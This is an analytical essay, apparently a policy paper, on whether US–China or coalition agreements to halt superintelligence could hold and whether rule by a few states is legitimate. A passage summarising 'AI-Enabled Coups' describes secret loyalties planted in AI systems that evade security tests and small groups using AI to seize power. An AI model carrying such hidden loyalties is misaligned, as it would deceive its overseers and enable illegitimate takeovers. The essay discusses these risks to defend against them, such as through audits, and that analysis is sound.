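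The models also treat a government as one person with one set of aims. Oye points out that arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has cancelled its own. An American president might want to match Chinese restraint and find that companies, investors and the Pentagon all object. A company might also cheat without its government's knowledge, and the other side would have to decide whether to punish a country for what one company did.

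Harm from the technology itself changes the sums most. In the simple model, a cheat that fails gets nothing, but an AI that nobody could control would be worse than nothing. Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, based on surveys of researchers. Let C be the cost of a catastrophe, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. If two states would share the prize equally, and one could be nearly sure of beating the other by cheating, then cheating is worth

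0.85 − 0.15C

This falls below an honest half share once C exceeds about 2.3. With five members, whose honest shares are smaller, C must exceed about 4.3. So anyone who thinks human extinction is even five times as bad as winning is good should keep the agreement, at least if the others do.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, is more hopeful. In the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, and that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. Chatham House expects lasting rules to emerge only after a crisis, when inaction is clearly worse for governments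 than cooperation. These views are compatible, because the shared interest Greminger describes probably exists, but leaders may not feel it strongly until something goes badly wrong. By then it may be too late for an agreement to help.

### Outsiders who catch up

A group that holds back gives everyone else time to close the gap. At the threefold yearly fall in computation that Scher and colleagues estimate, an outsider with a hundredth of the computing power it needs would catch up in

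ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

even if it never bought another chip. If its computing power also grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has since 2022, it would need only about two years. So denying chips to outsiders buys the group roughly two extra years in this example, which is useful for a short pause but not for a long one.

The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If the compute needed for a given training result kept falling threefold each year for 13 years, a training run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 6 × 10^19. That would take a little over two hours on 16 H100s, the number that MIRI's draft would let anyone own without registering them. The trend would probably slow if the big companies stopped their research, and it can't continue forever. But a group that wanted to wait until 2040 would almost certainly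 have to control research as well as chips, in many countries.

Outsiders also weaken the agreement before they catch up. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that they will make it worthless, members should give the next month 5 percent less weight. In the simple model with a δ of 0.95, this halves the detection delay that two members can tolerate, to less than seven months. Each member can also now excuse cheating by saying that somebody else will soon build the system anyway.

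The group could admit a country that catches up, as the Concert of Europe admitted France. But a third equal member would reduce each member's share from a half to a third, so cheating would become worthwhile at a lower chance of winning. The existing members would probably prefer to coerce the newcomer, at least while it was weak. That makes an exclusive group more attractive to its members and gives outsiders a stronger reason to work in secret.

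### Changes in relative power

A division that suits two members today may not suit them in three years. In the earlier example, America had a 60 percent chance of winning by cheating and China had a 30 percent chance. If China's chance rose to 40 percent, only one division would still work, and if it rose further, none would. The members could renegotiate up to that point, but the declining one would have to accept a smaller share each time. The original Intelsat did something like this by tying shares to use of the satellites. A formula for AI would need a measure that both sides trusted. Computing power is the easiest thing to count, but it favours the United States.

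Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is greatest when two states are nearly level, because a little corner-cutting can then decide the outcome. When the gap is larger, the leader can pause while the laggard sprints, which was The New Indian Express's objection to Amodei's plan. Narrowing the gap therefore does not always make an agreement safer. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and some of the team work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though this result does not help that campaign.

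NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China has already concluded that it gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up, because it is behind in models and chips. NIPP also objects to treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, since AI is a general technology and the real contest is over chips, factories and talent. The suspicion about China is reasonable, but it does not rule out a deal. A country that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to bargain, and verification is meant to stop it from speeding up while its rival complies. The objection to counting is more serious, though it applies less to chips and data centres than to models.

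### Leaders who leave office

Oye observes that political leaders in their final term are likely to care less about the future than leaders who expect to stay. In the simple model, suppose a leader has T months left and ignores everything that happens afterwards. In a group of n equal members, honesty brings the leader T/n months' worth of the prize, and cheating brings the whole prize until someone notices. The leader cheats if detection takes longer than T/n months. With one partner, that threshold is a year for a leader with two years left and three months for a leader with six months left.

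Trump's final term ends in January 2029, while Xi has no term limit. Neither is as selfish as the imagined leader, and a president at the end of a term may care a lot about how history will remember an agreement. A secret AI project would also need officials and engineers who expect to stay on under the next president. The larger risk is that a successor openly abandons the agreement. The Geneva talks on AI did not continue after the change of president in 2025, and the United States left the ABM Treaty under a president who had not signed it.

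A new leader can also make cooperation possible, as Gorbachev did with inspections. But an agreement lasting until 2040 would have to survive three American presidential elections and probably a change of leader in China. Its members could reduce the risk that a new leader withdraws by making leaving less attractive. Oye describes two ways to do this. Firms invest in machines that are useless outside a particular deal, and negotiators can divide one large exchange into many small ones, so that neither side ever has much to gain by walking away. Governments could move chips into monitored sites in matched steps. But they could not divide the decision to build a superintelligence this way, because the last step is worth more than all the others together.

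### Peace by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that rivals may restrain each other without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival could either lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They conclude that states will disable a threatening project before it succeeds, and they call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States could covertly sabotage a training run, launch cyberattacks or, as a last resort, use missiles.

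In the model, sabotage lowers q, the chance that a cheat wins permanently. Between two equals, a project that would otherwise succeed four times in five is no longer worth starting if the rival can wreck at least three in eight attempts. This deterrence requires neither inspections nor trust. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising for this reason, and adds that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, whereas in an ordinary race each side tries to slow only the other.

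The conditions are demanding, however, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several. Each side must communicate clear red lines to the other and be able to monitor them. Each must also be able and willing to sabotage a project, possibly more than once. Projects need security strong enough to keep criminals from stealing a model but weak enough for the rival to see what is happening and interfere. Companies are meanwhile trying to make their systems as secure as they can. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became too well protected for hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

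Nuclear deterrence is also a poor comparison because a country that suffers a nuclear attack knows it has happened and can retaliate with its surviving weapons. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, based on what it believes a data centre is computing. If it misses the decisive project, it may never get another chance. It may also strike the wrong project. Suppose one large training run in a hundred is dangerous, and intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of the dangerous runs and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Only about 15 percent of the flagged runs would be dangerous. A government that attacked every flagged run would mostly hit ordinary commercial projects, and the victims would have good reason to retaliate.

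Covert sabotage deters no one if engineers blame the failed training run on a software fault. The saboteur could reveal itself, but that would expose its methods and invite retaliation.

States would probably consider sabotage whatever any doctrine recommended, which is why MIRI's draft treaty tries to regulate it. The threat of sabotage could support an agreement by deterring members from leaving in secret. For the threat to replace an agreement, rivals would have to recognise the same red lines, tell innocent projects from dangerous ones and keep each attack limited. They could do all three much more reliably if they talked first, but they would then have most of an agreement already.

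## Whether rule by a few can be acceptable to everyone else

A small group could stay together for decades even if most people had good reason to reject it. The United States and China have about 1.76 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 21 percent. The nine founding members in Forethought's plan for an Intelsat for AGI have about 9 percent, so the United States and China are the more representative group by population. But Chinese citizens cannot vote out their national leaders, so if the two countries ran MIRI's draft treaty, only Americans, about 4 percent of humanity, could replace a government on its Council.

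Even Americans would have little control over their government's part in governing frontier AI. They choose a president on many issues at once, the president picks a delegation, and the delegation instructs the technical staff who decide which training runs are dangerous. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane point out in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that long chains of delegation can leave voters with only nominal influence.

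Rule by a few would give everyone else less say. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) criticizes the new channel between Washington and Beijing for leaving out the other 191 members of the United Nations, and warns that talks about stability between two powers could turn into rules for all. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI.

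Being left out can mean having no say in decisions, no share in the benefits or no protection from harm, and these do not always go together. Suppose Ghana stays outside Intelsat for AGI but follows its rules. It would have no vote, but as a country in good standing it would get some of the benefits and a promise of protection. Under MIRI's draft treaty, Ghana could join but would still have no vote on the Council. If the treaty worked, Ghanaians, like Americans, would be safe from superintelligence and would go without better models. Protection also has to cover harm from the governing group itself, which might bomb a data centre that turned out to be harmless.

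### The case for letting a few decide

A universal body might come too late. Governments began negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1973. It took effect in 1994 without the United States, which still has not joined. Suppose a near-universal AI treaty took ten years and a treaty between two countries took two, and that either would end the risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 3 percent a year until then, waiting for the larger treaty adds

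0.97² − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

or 20 percentage points. At 0.3 percent a year, it adds only about 2 points. People who disagree about whether to wait may therefore really disagree about the size of the danger.

If the danger is large, outsiders have the most to gain from a quick agreement. About four in five of the people killed in a global catastrophe would be from outside the United States and China, so someone in Lagos might be very glad of a halt even without having voted on it.

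A universal body would also be unfair in some ways. With one vote per state, Tuvalu's 10,000 people would count as much as India's 1.47 billion, and many votes would belong to governments that were not freely elected. Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that a global institution needs every state's consent, because tyrannies would then have a veto. They add that weak states generally have less to fear from strong states that act inside an institution than from those that act outside it.

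Two rulers are also safer than one as long as they distrust each other. If American inspectors used their visits to collect Brazilian companies' secrets, the Chinese government would have a reason to expose them. But this check fails when both governments want the same thing, such as keeping Brazilian competitors out.

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, defends the general principle behind this case, that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. He opposes global democracy for now because he thinks people in different countries do not yet depend on each other so much that they need a common legal order to treat one another justly. An AI that could kill everyone would undermine that premise. Greater danger strengthens both the reason to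 act quickly through a small group and everyone else's claim to a say.

### Why good treatment may not be enough

In *Democratically Binding*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2011) argues that a decision should include everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible agenda would probably affect. The principle is this broad because nobody can know exactly whom a decision will affect until it is made. Taken seriously, it leads to a single worldwide electorate. Goodin accepts that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable in the world as it is.

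Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to a basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* objects that if the right to take part depends on a person's interests, it is not obvious that everyone should have an equal right. This objection is fair for a worldwide vote on tariffs, where some people have much more at stake than others, but it is weaker for a decision about how much risk of extinction to accept.

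People who are not yet born cannot vote on decisions that will affect them. Goodin considers appointing guardians for them, but a good guardian has to know what they need and care enough to pursue it. He concludes that democratic principles require firm limits on what today's majority may do to them. The same reasoning applies to people whose countries have no say in governing AI. The American and Chinese governments know little about what Ghanaians want from AI and have little reason to put it first, so a binding limit on what those governments may do would be worth more to Ghana than a promise to act for all humanity.

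Philip Pettit's objection to rule by a few would apply even if the few kept every promise. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* defines people as dominated when someone has the power to interfere in their choices without their permission or control. A benevolent despot or colonial government dominates people even if it treats them well, because nothing forces it to keep doing so. Pettit applies this to whole peoples too, and holds that no other state, international agency or multinational company should dominate them.

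He suggests two tests of freedom within a state. Free people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference, and when a public decision goes against them, they can see it as bad luck rather than someone's ill will. MIRI's draft would fail both tests for a Brazilian university that wanted to train a mid-sized model. The university's director would have reason to flatter the American and Chinese inspectors. If one of them refused permission without giving reasons, she could not tell whether the model was dangerous or the Chinese government was unhappy about the soybean trade.

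Pettit thinks that only states that represent their people have a valid claim against outside domination. *The Domination of States* replies that dominating an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, at least in their power to decide how they are governed. This is a serious problem for a coalition of democracies that ignores autocracies. A Vietnamese farmer with no real vote at home is no better off if foreigners disregard her government for not being freely elected.

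Supporters of joint rule can answer that outsiders already live under this kind of power, as the June 2026 directive showed. But outsiders can still use open Chinese models, and joint control might take away that option.

### If early control never ends

An unfair arrangement is easier to accept if it is temporary, but privileges tend to outlast the situation that created them. The five permanent members of the Security Council have kept their vetoes since 1945, partly because any amendment to the UN Charter needs their consent.

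Early control of AI could be even harder to undo. Governments have always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can desert, strike or refuse to pay. A government would depend on far fewer people if AI systems did its fighting and administration and produced most of its revenue. It could also use its lead in AI to build the next generation of systems first, and so keep that lead.

Goodin argues that one electorate has no right to bind later ones, because each has an equal claim to make its own laws. By that standard, a permanent settlement would be wrong even if every adult alive voted for it. The interim terms of Intelsat for AGI could last until 2045, when a child born in 2027 would turn 18.

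A small ruling group is far from certain to keep its power permanently, since rivals may copy whatever it builds and the group may fall apart. An open race could also end with one permanent winner, perhaps sooner. The risk of permanent rule is therefore a weak argument for a race, but a strong one for choosing a group that outsiders could later join or replace.

### Would democracies restrain each other?

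The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the plan for Intelsat for AGI, thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. Each member would fear losing power to the others and would therefore insist on checks and balances. He also thinks few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader is much less likely to want this than a randomly chosen one.

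The argument about the median works if every leader has an equal vote. Suppose each of nine leaders has a 10 percent chance of wanting to be a dictator, independently of the others. The chance that at least five do is about 0.09 percent, or one in 1,100. But the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, so the median leader, weighted by votes, would always be the American president. The chance that a would-be dictator controls ordinary decisions would therefore still be 10 percent.

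Major decisions are safer if they also need the agreement of six of the nine founders, as the plan's summary says. A would-be dictator in Washington would then need five others to agree. If only leaders with the same ambition would agree, the chance of such a majority is about one in 23,000. The real chance must be higher, because the same war or recession can bring several strongmen to power at once, and a frightened ally might give in to an American president without sharing his ambitions.

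Mutual fear would also restrain Washington less once the allies had handed over their chips and money, because a president who seized the half of the data centres on American soil might not care about losing a vote.

A leader with advanced AI might not need the public's support. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom could refuse. Leaders could avoid relying on soldiers and officials by replacing them with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty that security tests missed and that appeared only after the military had started using them. A few senior people could also keep the best systems for themselves and use them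 for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

A coalition could make it harder for a small group to seize power using AI. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI suggests rules to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Engineers from other founding states, whose careers wouldn't depend on the American president, could look for secret loyalties, and no official would have exclusive access if all the founders had the same models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend similar audits and sharing. But they also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which is hard to reconcile with a monopoly on AGI that would leave a plotter only one project to capture.

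Joint rule by the United States and China would offer less protection. An American president who cancelled elections but kept the AI agreement would not be a problem for Beijing, and might even be a more predictable partner. MacAskill's coalition is probably better than an American project that answers only to Washington, but mostly because of the foreign auditors, the split encryption keys and the founders' veto. Having only democracies as members adds little if one of them can outvote the rest.

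### What a group may do without asking

*Defining the demos* disagrees with views like Goodin's. It argues that democracy is about people acting together, so what a group may permissibly do matters more than who takes part in its decisions. A person may generally run her own life as long as she does not injure others, and similar limits may apply to a people.

On this view, the United States and China need nobody's permission to stop training their own models, but they need a stronger justification to stop Brazil from training its own. Preventing a serious danger would justify it, much as a town may forbid a resident to store dynamite in his flat. That reason justifies banning only work that is actually dangerous, so a limit low enough to cover ordinary chatbots would need a different justification.

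A group that builds superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk that it will lose control of the system, and gains power over them if it keeps control. It therefore needs more consent than a group that only forbids building superintelligence, as long as the group imposing the ban obeys its own limits. The developers racing to build superintelligence today don't have this consent either, which is one of the best arguments for restraining them.

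Even a ban that applies equally to everyone would affect some more than others. The Tribune notes India's long-standing view that AI governance must not become a way to freeze the gap in capability, which is roughly what a ban would do. A ban also harms people, such as a patient in Laos who dies of a disease that a better model might have helped to cure. These harms grow each year, so a short ban is easier to justify than one that lasts decades.

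An institution that can use military force must meet a still higher standard. Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies like the World Trade Organization (WTO), which generally do not use coercion and need states' consent for their major actions. MIRI's draft would allow attacks on states that never joined. An institution with that power is more like a government, and being useful would not be enough to justify it. Intelsat for AGI would build superintelligence and bar countries that broke its training limit from AI-related trade, so it would need the consent of outsiders for both.

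### Making a small group more acceptable

Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard of legitimacy that an undemocratic institution could meet. They define legitimacy as the right to rule, and argue that it requires less than full justice because progress towards justice depends on working institutions. Under their standard, an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states. It should not persist in violating basic human rights, should not be clearly worse than a feasible alternative, and should broadly do what it claims to do. It should also give outsiders enough information to check its conduct and challenge its goals.

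People outside the ruling group would accept lower standards from an institution if the alternative were bad enough and the institution were able and willing to correct its faults. Supporters of rule by a small group can fairly ask for some leniency on these grounds, but they would have to show how the group would correct its faults.

Consent is hard to judge. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak state joins the WTO voluntarily when staying out would be so costly. Countries that refused to join MIRI's treaty would lose their supply of AI chips, so their signatures would be weak evidence that they approved of it.

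Five remedies address different kinds of exclusion, at different costs:

| Remedy | Exclusion it reduces | Cost in speed | Cost in great-power support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | From decisions, but only later | Low until renewal | Moderate |
| Open admission rules | From decisions and benefits | Rises as members join | High if new members can block decisions |
| Benefit shares | From benefits | Almost none | Depends on the amount |
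| Public inspection reports | From protection | Low | Moderate, because of secrecy |
| Outsiders' vetoes | From decisions and protection | High unless they are narrow | Very high |

An expiry date on the group's powers helps only if the limits on training outlast it. If both ended together, outsiders would fear the deadline as much as the members did and would renew almost anything. It would be better to keep the limits and end the members' special votes unless most other states agreed to renew them.

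The non-nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up much of their leverage by agreeing to extend it indefinitely. In 1995, 25 years after the treaty took effect, its members had to decide how long to extend it. The non-nuclear states obtained new promises on disarmament, but without another renewal deadline they could not use the same leverage again. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might have to reaffirm such treaties periodically, which would avoid this mistake. For AI, the deadline should also depend on what the systems can do, because a fixed date could come after the few states or developers in charge had gained permanent control.

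Open admission rules would let outsiders join without relying on the goodwill of existing members. Under the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI, opponents need two-thirds of the votes to turn away a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules. That is much better for applicants than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which a single member can keep India out. A meaningful stake would still be expensive, although members could contribute goods and services as well as money, which might include land or electricity for data centres.

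Benefit shares are easy to promise, but how much each country gets depends on the formula. Suppose Intelsat for AGI made a profit of $1 trillion a year and paid out the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing, half by population and half equally among countries. The first half would come to about $6 a person. The second would give each country about $256 million, which is 17 cents a person in India and about $26,000 a person in Tuvalu. The payments would not slow any decision, but a country could lose them if the members voted that it was no longer in good standing. An independent court could decide this instead, so that the money did not depend on the members' goodwill.

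Public inspection reports would probably achieve the most for the effort involved. A report could state whether each site had kept to the limits, how many inspections each government had refused, and why inspectors had rejected a training run, all without describing how anyone's models worked. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. They accept that negotiators may take more aggressive positions in public, so the talks could stay private. Somebody also has to read the reports critically, which the UN's scientific panel, universities and campaign groups could do. If China refused an inspection, publishing the refusal couldn't force it to accept one.

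Only a veto would let outsiders stop a decision when it is made. The more outsiders who must object to block a proposal, the fewer proposals would fail. Suppose the five regional groups of states at the UN each had an independent 20 percent chance of objecting to a proposal. About 67 percent of proposals would fail if any one group could block them, and about 6 percent would fail if blocking required three.

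The veto could also cover only steps that are hard to reverse, such as loosening a training limit or deploying the first superintelligence. Emergency cuts to a limit would be exempt, so outsiders could not delay them. An attack on a non-member is the hardest case, because outsiders have the most reason to want a veto there, but a secret project might leave no time for a vote.

Washington and Beijing would probably refuse other countries even a narrow veto unless they needed something from them. The Netherlands and South Korea could demand one in exchange for helping to control the chip supply, but they would have to do so before signing. The Tribune similarly advises India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" for the US–China Dialogue before the two governments settle the definitions.
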